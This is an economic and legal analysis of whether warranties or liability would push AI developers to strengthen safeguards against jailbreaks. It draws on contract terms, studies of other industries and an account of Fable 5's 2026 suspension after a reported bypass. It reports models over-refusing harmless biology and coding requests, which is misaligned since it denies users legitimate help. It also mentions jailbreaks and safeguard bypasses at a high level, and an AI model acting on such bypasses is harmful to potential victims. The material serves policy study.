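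Cyber warranties seem to be mostly marketing, with some value as disclosure. They have probably changed how customers configure security products more than how companies build them, because customers have to meet the warranty conditions. None of these studies measured whether a product stopped more attacks after its seller began to offer a warranty.

An AI warranty could be similarly useful as a form of disclosure, even if the payments were trivial. To write one, a developer would have to state which jailbreaks it expected its safeguards to stop, and for how long. AI developers now face little commercial pressure to do this. Woods found no security warranties on ordinary software, even though attackers target it too, and AI developers have mostly followed the same practice.

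### What AI developers disclaim

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers get its models "as is". Anthropic warrants that it is authorised to sign the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It makes no promise about how well its safeguards work, and customers are responsible for checking whether the model's answers suit their purposes.

If a customer has a claim, the contract limits Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. The limit also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Suppose a retailer pays Anthropic $240,000 a year and loses $20 million after someone jailbreaks its AI agent. The retailer could recover at most 1.2% of the loss, and only if it showed that Anthropic had breached a duty, which is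 difficult when the contract promises nothing about jailbreaks.

Even with liability capped at a year's fees, a developer could owe its entire revenue for the year if every customer could claim the full amount after the same universal jailbreak. The cap therefore still leaves developers with an incentive to prevent one. They avoid the liability mainly by not making any promise that a jailbreak would breach.

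The cap does not bind people who never agreed to the contract, and they can still sue Anthropic under tort law. But if they sue over use that violated Anthropic's Usage Policy, another clause requires the customer whose account was involved to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. This applies even if one of the customer's users broke the policy, and the cap does not limit what the customer might owe.

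If a stranger jailbroke the retailer's customer service agent and used it to defraud people, who then sued Anthropic, the retailer might have to pay even though Anthropic's safeguards had failed. It could avoid paying to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the contract, but weak safeguards would not obviously count as any of these. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void a clause that shifted liability this way, but only for catastrophes.

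OpenAI also limits what business customers can recover to the fees they paid in the past twelve months, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online contracts. The wording ConductAtlas quotes makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, among other things, so a customer could try to recover more by showing that OpenAI had been grossly negligent about its safeguards. Anthropic's contract has no such exception, although the law in some places may impose one.

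OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what an AI agent does on their behalf. Users decide what access and authority to give the agent and must supervise it appropriately. OpenAI excludes experimental services from its indemnities and disclaims all warranties for them, as far as the law allows. New features may have the least tested safeguards, so this exclusion could remove cover where customers need it most.

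### Promises about copyright

AI developers are much more generous about copyright. If a copyright owner sues a paying customer over text a model produced, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, without applying its usual cap. The promise also covers claims about its training data. It does not cover customers who knew or should have known that they were infringing rights, or claims arising from material the customer supplied.

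OpenAI makes a similar promise, but withdraws it if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features. A user who jailbreaks a model has arguably ignored its safety features. If so, a customer could lose its protection against copyright claims because of a jailbreak by a user it doesn't know.

Microsoft has gone furthest in tying its promise to particular safeguards. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith, Microsoft's president, and Nowbar, its chief legal officer, promised in 2023 that the company would defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims and pay any judgments or settlements. They wrote that customers were worried about such claims and that Microsoft should take responsibility for the problem because it was charging for the product. The promise covered only customers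 who left the built-in filters on and did not try to produce infringing material.

In November 2023, Microsoft extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets companies build their own products on OpenAI's models. These customers can change many of the safety settings themselves, so Microsoft had to specify which ones to keep. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out the requirements:

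| Product or use | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| Any product built on the service | Instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report of the results |
| Writing text | Turn on the filter that blocks protected text, and the filter that blocks jailbreaks |
| Writing code | Turn on the filter that blocks or labels protected code, and the filter that blocks jailbreaks; if the code filter only labels, obey any licence it cites |
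| Images and other uses | Nothing further |

A customer that wants Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met the requirements and hand over the test report. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers usually have six months to comply. Cyber warranties also impose conditions, but fewer, and most are easier to check. An arbitrator can check whether a filter was on, but the parties may disagree about what counts as "proper maintenance".

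Under one requirement, customers must choose between speed and protection. Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter, which makes the product feel faster by checking an answer after the user has started to receive it. The user may therefore see copied text before the filter catches it. Since May 2024, Microsoft has refused to cover text that the filter flags late, though it still covers code if the customer complies with the licence.

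This arrangement is in effect a warranty on a safeguard. Suppose a customer keeps the filters on, and the model reproduces a newspaper article that the text filter misses. If the newspaper sues the customer, Microsoft pays. Microsoft therefore bears the cost when its filter fails, and a better filter should mean fewer lawsuits. The trigger, a lawsuit, is also easy to recognise.

Microsoft presumably requires the jailbreak filter because jailbreaks could make a model reproduce copyrighted material, but it does not promise that the filter will work. If a user gets past the filter and the answer infringes a copyright, nothing in the list of requirements would deprive the customer of its protection. Microsoft may therefore already bear the cost of some jailbreaks that lead to copyright claims rather than crimes.

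### Whether the copyright promise changed the product

In November 2023, Microsoft extended its copyright promise to the Azure OpenAI Service and announced a preview of its protected-text filter. It required customers to use the filter from 1 December. According to Microsoft's *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024), the filter compares the model's answers with an index of song lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web pages, and reports whether it has found a match.

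The timing suggests that Microsoft planned the filter and the promise together, but it does not show that the promise led Microsoft to build the filter. Shao attributes the filter to customers' worries about infringement, which is also the reason Smith and Nowbar give for the promise, so Microsoft would have had a reason to build the filter without the promise. The filter could also have influenced the promise, because a good filter makes it less risky for a company to promise more. When Microsoft first made its promise in September 2023, its Copilots already had filters to reduce copying.

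Better evidence would be how often the filter missed protected text before and after the promise, or how much Microsoft spent on the filter compared with a similar company that had promised nothing. These documents include neither. The effect on customers is clearer, because a customer that turns off a required filter loses a valuable protection. Smith and Nowbar expected this, and wrote that requiring customers to use the filters would create incentives for everyone to respect copyright.

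### No similar promise about misuse

Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's service terms and Microsoft's copyright commitment contain no warranty that safeguards will resist jailbreaks or prevent misuse. Some large customers may have negotiated one privately, since Anthropic allows changes to its terms if both sides sign them. Anthropic's standard terms instead make the customer pay for some claims over misuse.

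Developers have several reasons to treat copyright differently. Customers feared that copyright owners would sue them, so promising to cover those claims helped sell the product. Customers have less to fear when a stranger uses the same model to attack someone else. Copyright infringement is also easier to prove, because a court can compare the model's output with the original. The owner of a song can usually recognize it, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model. Finally, misuse of a model could contribute to deaths, whereas the harm from copyright infringement, though it can lead to very expensive claims, is not physical.

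Developers also have their own reasons to defend customers against copyright claims. These claims raise legal questions that affect developers' own right to train and sell models, and an indemnity usually lets the developer choose the lawyers and run the defence. Winning a case for one customer could protect sales to all of them. Developers would gain no similar benefit from defending a customer whose chatbot had helped a criminal.

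A developer could still adapt Microsoft's arrangement to some kinds of misuse. In the earlier example, the victims of the jailbroken customer service agent might sue the retailer instead of Anthropic. Anthropic could agree to defend the retailer and pay any judgment, provided the retailer had kept the jailbreak filter on, limited what the agent could do and saved its logs. An arbitrator could check all three conditions. Under this arrangement, the developer would pay for some failures whose costs now fall on its customers. It would not help victims who had no claim against the retailer or who never discovered how the fraud worked.

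## What statistical studies of other industries found

The studies of cyber warranties did not measure whether security products improved after their sellers promised to pay for failures. Better data exist for some other industries, and economists have used data on aircraft engines, manufactured goods and medical implants to find out what companies did when they bore more of the cost of failure.

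### Aircraft engines

Rolls-Royce maintains airlines' engines under two kinds of contract. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so Rolls-Royce earns more from engines that need more repairs. Under a performance contract, the airline pays a fee for each hour the engine flies and nothing extra for repairs, so Rolls-Royce loses money when an engine spends time in the workshop.

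*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) used Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007 to compare the reliability of aircraft engines with and without performance contracts. A 2009 draft gives the data and calculations. The sample has 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers, and 79% of the engines had performance contracts. The study measures reliability by the number of flying hours between removals, when mechanics take an engine off the aircraft for repair or maintenance. The records include 1,076 removals.

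At first sight, the performance contracts seem to have made engines less reliable:

| Comparison | Difference under performance contracts |
|---|---|
| Simple averages | 343 fewer hours between removals |
| Adjusted for the engine's model and age | 255 fewer hours |
| Also adjusted for which customers choose these contracts | 790 more hours |

The last adjustment matters because airlines choose their own contracts. An airline that works its engines hard expects more repairs, so it has more to gain from a fixed hourly fee. Its engines will also wear out sooner, however well Rolls-Royce maintains them.

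To separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the choice, Guajardo and colleagues estimated two equations:

z = 1 if (effect of fleet size and engine model) + υ > 0, and otherwise z = 0

hours between removals = (effect of age and engine model) + δ × z + ε

Here z is 1 for an engine with a performance contract, and δ is the number of hours the contract adds. The unmeasured factors that affect the choice of contract go into υ, and those that affect reliability go into ε. If hard use leads airlines to choose performance contracts and also wears out their engines, υ will tend to be high when ε is low. The estimated correlation between υ and ε was −0.455.

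Fleet size helps in estimating δ because customers with large fleets chose performance contracts more often. The median fleet was nine engines for customers with performance contracts and two for the others. When a customer with a very small fleet chose a performance contract, the calculation treats the choice as a sign of some unmeasured reason, such as hard use, and adjusts for it.

The finding depends heavily on this correction, which moves the estimate by more than 1,000 hours, a shift larger than the final effect. The correction assumes that fleet size has no direct effect on reliability. If large airlines also take better care of their engines, the contract's estimated effect would include some of the benefit of that care. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 90% confidence interval, which allows for similarities among engines with the same owner, runs from 32 to 1,548 hours. Other versions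 of the calculation give gains of 391 to 887 hours.

The improvement is 10% to 25% in the draft and 25% to 40% in the published article. The contracts seem fairly likely to have made engines more reliable, but it is less clear by how much.

The gain probably came more from maintenance than from design. In the published article, Guajardo and colleagues wrote that the results are consistent with more frequent scheduled maintenance and with better care each time an engine came in. The airlines may also have contributed, because they could ask for a check without paying for it. In the draft, the researchers had suggested that redesign might be a manufacturer's most powerful option, but their method could hardly detect its effect. They compared engines of the same model under different contracts, so an improvement to every engine of that model would have helped both groups equally.

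For an AI developer, maintenance means monitoring use and patching safeguards. The engine study suggests that having to pay for failures could improve this work. The model by Bakshi and colleagues could not show this because it took reliability as given. Rolls-Royce can take more care over one airline's engines, but a classifier usually protects all of a developer's customers. A warranty for a few customers might therefore benefit all of them, but the developer might spend too little on safeguards because improving them would reduce its payments only to those few.

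Engines are also easier to improve than AI safeguards because no attackers are looking for ways around each fix. A maintenance schedule that prevented failures last year will probably prevent them next year. Each engine rarely needs removing, but a fleet produces enough removals to show whether a contract is working. If the AI industry had one serious case of misuse a year, it would take more than a thousand years to collect as many failures as this study had. An AI contract could come closer to the engine contracts by charging for something more frequent, such as each hour that a reported jailbreak goes unfixed.

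### Liability and research spending

The engine contracts dealt with losses to the buyer. Product liability law also makes manufacturers pay for injuries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that, at the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. A company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research would have spent 2.3%.

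Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. The association was stronger for research into products than for research into ways of making them, which fits the courts' increased attention to defective designs at the time.

A comparison like this cannot easily show whether liability causes research. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, acknowledges this difficulty and describes related work with Moore, in which industries with many patents or rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales. New products may attract lawsuits, in which case some of the 15% reflects research's effect on liability. More research also does not necessarily make products safer.

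Viscusi is on balance pessimistic about product liability, partly because of one study that did look at deaths. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared American states that limited liability with states that did not, and found that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, between 1981 and 2000. States that pass such reforms may differ in other ways, but the result is at least a reason not to assume that more liability means more safety.

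Viscusi also objects that companies cannot predict what they will owe. By 2008, courts had awarded punitive damages of at least $100 million on 100 occasions. A company that cannot estimate how much a safer design would save it in damages has a weak reason to pay for one. This is more of a problem for liability law than for a warranty, which can state the payment in advance.

A typical warranty would also be at the low end of the range. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a single $50 million payment would be 0.25% of that revenue. Unlimited liability for a catastrophe could be at the high end, where Viscusi and Moore found less innovation. Their data come from factories more than 40 years ago, so we can't use them to tell where the turning point would be for an AI company.

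Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that the case for product liability is weak for many products because companies already lose sales when their products are unsafe. That pressure is weaker when a product is misused, because the victim is often not a customer.

### The suppliers that stopped selling

Medical implants are the clearest case of liability driving companies away. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then found that its implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 after many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money.

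DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $25,000 per plaintiff. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants were under way at the same time.

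DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers did the same. In one industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had the insurance or assets to honour them.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new implants by counting patents. They sorted 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow categories, and classed a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had other reasons to hold back, and compared the remaining implant categories with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy.

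After 1990, categories for other devices averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously averaged 0.52 fewer than the others, so without the lawsuits they might have averaged 1.54. They fell short of that by 0.56, or 36%. By 1995 the shortfall was about 0.9 patents a year.

This comparison is more convincing than Viscusi and Moore's because the rise in liability was sudden and came from outside most of the companies affected. The two groups of patents had followed similar trends until 1990. American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. That difference is hard to explain by patients becoming wary of all implants, which would have hurt foreign companies too. Galasso and Luo estimate that companies moving researchers from implants to other devices explains at most 17% of the effect. The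 version they published in a journal in 2022 has the same main conclusion.

They explain the suppliers' behaviour with a short model. Let 1 be the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material, and l the supplier's expected liability for each unit. If the possible prices that buyers would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the supplier earns most by charging

p = (1 + l) / 2

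With no liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells to half the possible buyers. If the liability, l, is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and sells to a quarter. Once l reaches 1, no buyer would pay enough to cover the liability, so the supplier leaves the market. It loses very little by leaving if most of its sales are elsewhere, as DuPont's were, and its research need not suffer. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the suppliers' own polymer patents.

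In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later but did not rise above its earlier trend, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year. They did not subtract the harm from any injuries those devices might have caused, so this is not an estimate of the overall harm from liability.

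They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen, and the two cases are closely alike in some respects. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose product to many industries, and some of its riskiest customers bring in very little of its revenue. If it had to pay for misuse in biology, it might stop serving small biotechnology companies instead of building a better classifier for them. It could also demand indemnities, as Anthropic's commercial terms already do for some claims.

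But DuPont had almost no way to make a jaw implant safer, because it sold a raw material and Vitek designed the product. A developer that runs its own model controls the safeguards, so DuPont's position is closer to that of a developer that has released a model's weights.

### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo later studied companies that could redesign their products. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, using applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to count new products and records of large consolidated lawsuits to identify which companies were being sued.

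During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category at issue. Rivals selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new ones, but the drop was smaller. Neither effect spread to other categories, and the rate of new products recovered soon after the case ended. The companies did not file fewer patents, so they seem to have delayed products more than they gave up on research.

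The devices that did come out during and after the lawsuits were safer. Reports of problems with them were less likely to involve deaths or injuries, and the companies filed more safety-related patents. This is the closest that the evidence from other industries comes to showing that paying for failures leads to safer designs, although the companies also brought fewer designs to market during the lawsuits.

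Galasso and Luo checked whether the lawsuits caused the delays by using two regulatory factors that affected litigation. First, the FDA had for years kept reports of problems with 100 categories of device in a database that it did not disclose, and the availability of public reports substantially affected how likely a lawsuit was. Second, in 2008 the Supreme Court protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state lawsuits, and litigation over them fell. Neither factor had much to do with whether a company was about to launch a new product, and the analyses of both confirmed the original result.

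The database matters for AI because developers hold most of the records of misuse, much as the FDA held those reports. A duty to pay might therefore have little effect unless developers must also disclose their records.

Lawyers also advise device companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a plaintiff may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. The same advice could be dangerous for an AI developer, because a jailbreak may need a patch within hours and other attackers could use it while the developer hesitated. A warranty could avoid this problem by stating that a repair is not an admission of fault. If the warranty relied on a test that an arbitrator could repeat, most claims could also be settled in much less than seven years.

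### Improve, carry on or leave

Suppliers have withdrawn from other industries too. Viscusi reports in *Liability* that American production of private aircraft had almost ceased by the 1990s. Victims were suing the manufacturers after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. Viscusi also reports that ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines against five serious childhood diseases left the market as liability costs rose. These cases were chosen because something went wrong, and Rose-Ackerman (1994) warns in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* that such anecdotes are an unreliable guide to how liability affects innovation. But they are consistent with the implant study, which has a comparison group.

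What separates these companies from Rolls-Royce is mainly whether they could reduce the payments at a cost that their sales would bear. Suppose a developer makes a profit of M from some group of customers before any payments for failure. Its expected payments are L with its present safeguards, and would fall to K if it spent C on better ones. It can then choose among three results:

- improve the safeguards and earn M − K − C
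- carry on as before and earn M − L
- stop serving these customers and earn nothing

If biology customers bring in $30 million, expected payments are $40 million, and $8 million of work on safeguards would reduce those payments to $5 million, the developer does best by doing the work and earning $17 million. If the same customers bring in only $10 million, the developer would lose $3 million by improving its safeguards and $30 million by carrying on as before, so it stops serving them. DuPont earned very little from the sales in question, faced very large expected payments, and could not spend money to reduce them. Rolls-Royce had a profitable business and could keep its costs down by taking better care of the engines.

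An AI developer seldom has to choose between serving a whole market and leaving it, because it can leave part of the market by refusing more requests. A website that can be sued over its users' posts has a similar reason to delete any that might be unlawful, since a lawful post is usually worth little to the website. In both cases, users bear most of the loss.

A warranty seems less likely than open-ended liability to cause this kind of retreat, because it can cap L and cover only failures the developer can prevent. The cap would have to be small enough that the risky customers were still worth serving, and large enough to justify C. In the example with $10 million of profit, no cap meets both conditions, because C and K together exceed M. The developer could raise its prices if its biology customers would pay more.

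Retreat by developers might not reduce the danger. Foreign implant makers suffered less than American ones because they could buy materials elsewhere. Similarly, a biologist or a criminal whom one developer refuses can turn to another company's model, perhaps one with open weights and no working safeguards.

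## What developers did when safeguard failures became costly

The studies of engines and implants show how companies outside AI responded when failures became expensive. The nearest equivalent for AI safeguards came in June 2026, when a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 led to a government order that took the model offline for more than two weeks. The comparison with a warranty is loose because Anthropic did not have to pay anyone.

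### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

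At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Soon after 5 p.m., a letter from the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without the government's approval. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

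Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline.

### Whether the bypass was serious

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities it revealed as minor and already known. Anthropic objected that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, developers could release almost no new models. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which supports its view that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have.

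Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, did not think it described a bypass. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her explanation that Fable 5 would not review some code for security problems but would repair it. Defenders need this kind of help every day. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

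The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks also argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the problem.

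Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks. Its documentation reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed one for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. So Anthropic and officials disagreed partly about what the company had promised. Anthropic thought it had promised to make serious jailbreaks difficult, while some officials seem to have expected it to prevent jailbreaks or withdraw the model when one appeared.

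The public evidence on the narrower question of uplift favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have since examined the old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong.

The bypass may have been only part of the reason for the order. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, though a White House official told Axios that the dispute was unrelated.

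CNAS also reports that in April the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak is a worse failure than a narrow bypass, but this one did not lead to an export-control order. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level. The penalty therefore seems to have depended more on how capable the model was than on how badly its safeguards failed.

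### What Anthropic changed

Several of Anthropic's largest investments in safeguards came before the order, so the order cannot explain them. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It also widened the safety margin and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic says the data requirement had real costs with customers.

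| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Doubled the cyber safeguards staff, widened the safety margin, blocked almost all biology requests, and required data retention | None that was specific to a failure of Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Agreed to tell users when it limited help with developing advanced AI models | Users' complaints |
| 12 June to 1 July | Trained a classifier on the reported bypass, opened a reporting channel, began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards | The export-control order |
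| 7 August | Reduced blocking of biology requests by about 85% | Users' complaints |
| 1 September | Released Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users | Customers looking for alternatives |

The 11 June change was a response to what the programmer Simon Willison called a huge outcry. It shows that a developer may change a safeguard quickly without a government order or a payment.

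Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something like this. Anthropic also says its classifiers are not meant to block debugging or fixing known vulnerabilities, so many of these refusals are mistakes by the company's own definition.

Fable 5 was already refusing many requests. When its classifiers block a request, a less capable model answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests before launch, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. SC Media reported that security researchers had complained publicly that harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post or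 writing secure code, triggered the safeguards.

The order made the consequences of a missed bypass more serious for Anthropic, and the company responded by blocking more, as the threshold formula in the economic models predicts. Customers then put pressure on Anthropic to block less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. By September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

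The refusals seem to have come first because Anthropic did not want to hold back its model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately started with a very broad classifier, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained it, releasing the improved version two months after launch. The new version still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists benefited much less than people asking about their lab results.

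A developer can make a model refuse more requests immediately, but building a better classifier takes months. If a warranty required the full payment for failures from the first day, refusing more requests would be the developer's only quick way to reduce the risk. The parties could instead start with a small payment and increase it over the first few months, whereas payments under ordinary product warranties usually decrease over time.

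### How far the case resembles a warranty

None of these accounts includes a figure for Anthropic's losses. If Fable 5 would have earned $10 million a day, and half of that spending moved to Anthropic's other models, the suspension cost about $90 million in revenue. The larger risk was probably to the company's value. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed for an IPO. A 1% fall in that valuation would have been almost $10 billion, so a $50 million warranty would have added very little to Anthropic's incentive to prevent such a public failure.

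Because the loss also grew with each day offline, the order was more like the penalty contracts that Bakshi and colleagues studied than a single payment. Such penalties can lead a seller to overspend on fast repairs. Anthropic produced a fix within weeks, which targeted one jailbreak technique and also caused more refusals of harmless requests. Round-the-clock monitoring and the reporting channel could help with other jailbreaks too. But nobody outside the company has measured whether Fable 5 became harder to misuse overall.

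A warranty is supposed to make a developer more careful before anything goes wrong. The order does not test whether that would work, because Anthropic did not know before launch that it could lose the model over a narrow bypass. Later developers know this and may build stronger safeguards, or they may put more effort into good relations with the government. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing system.

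There is not much else to compare it with. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but that attack did not involve a jailbreak.

### When it pays not to look

Anthropic could not ignore the Amazon report, because the government had it too. Developers learn of many other failures only if they look for them, and the threat of a lawsuit may discourage them from looking.

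Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company can use careful product testing in court to show that it took reasonable care. But the same test records may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products have faced this problem for decades. Regulators can penalise many of these manufacturers for failing to test, but AI developers in the United States face no comparable regime.

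An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims can seldom prove carelessness, so they win only one case in five. If the developer spends $500,000 looking, it finds the flaw and partly fixes it, which halves the chance of harm, but its records then help victims win four cases in five.

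| | Chance of harm | Chance that victims win | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does not look | 10% | 20% | $2 million |
| Developer looks and partly fixes the flaw | 5% | 80% | $4 million |

Looking for problems makes the public safer but costs the developer $2.5 million more than not looking, including the search. The developer would save money only if the fix brought the chance of harm below about 1.9%. A developer that expected to find problems it could fix completely would still look. Jailbreaks often can't be fixed completely, because a patch stops one technique and leaves similar ones.

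If the developer had to pay for the harm whether or not it had been careless, and victims could always prove their case, looking would reduce its expected payments from $10 million to $5 million. This seems to favour strict liability, or a warranty. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence of recklessness could still increase what a jury awards. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Because the developer would have to pay for any harm they could prove, it would have even more reason to avoid creating that proof.

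Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If customers use the model on the developer's computers, the developer's logs may show that a criminal used it in a cyberattack. If people run their own copies, victims will often struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Releasing the weights is therefore easier to defend in court, even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence law, but not under strict liability, the developer also has to consider that a jury might blame it for releasing the weights without a good reason.

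A warranty would have the same weakness if customers needed the developer's logs to make a claim. It would work better if outsiders could establish that a safeguard had failed, for example through testing by independent teams. The developer would then have a strong reason to find the flaws before those teams did.

This argument rests mainly on incentives and experience with other products, and Ramakrishnan does not measure how much AI developers test. The first lawsuits give examples of both effects. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and published the results. A developer that expects such suits has a reason to test enough to defend itself, but perhaps less reason to investigate a danger it might be unable to remove.

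Anthropic's decision to keep customers' data for 30 days also conflicts with the theory, because those records could help a plaintiff. But if the company keeps to that schedule, most will have been deleted long before a victim finds a lawyer.

### What happens to a jailbreak report

Developers can also avoid learning of failures by making them hard to report. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe the difficulties people face when they try to report failures.

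In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. xAI sent only an automatic reply. Google directs people to feedback buttons and a legal form, where it warns that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

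OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through the bounty programmes described earlier. Researchers have to apply and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. Someone who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. Some researchers refuse to sign, and many publish their jailbreaks on social media instead.

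The developers also decide how serious each report is, often by criteria they do not publish. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release, finds that they listen but dispute the severity and set their own deadlines for repairs. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. A warranty would add a financial reason, because a lower severity rating could save the developer millions of dollars.

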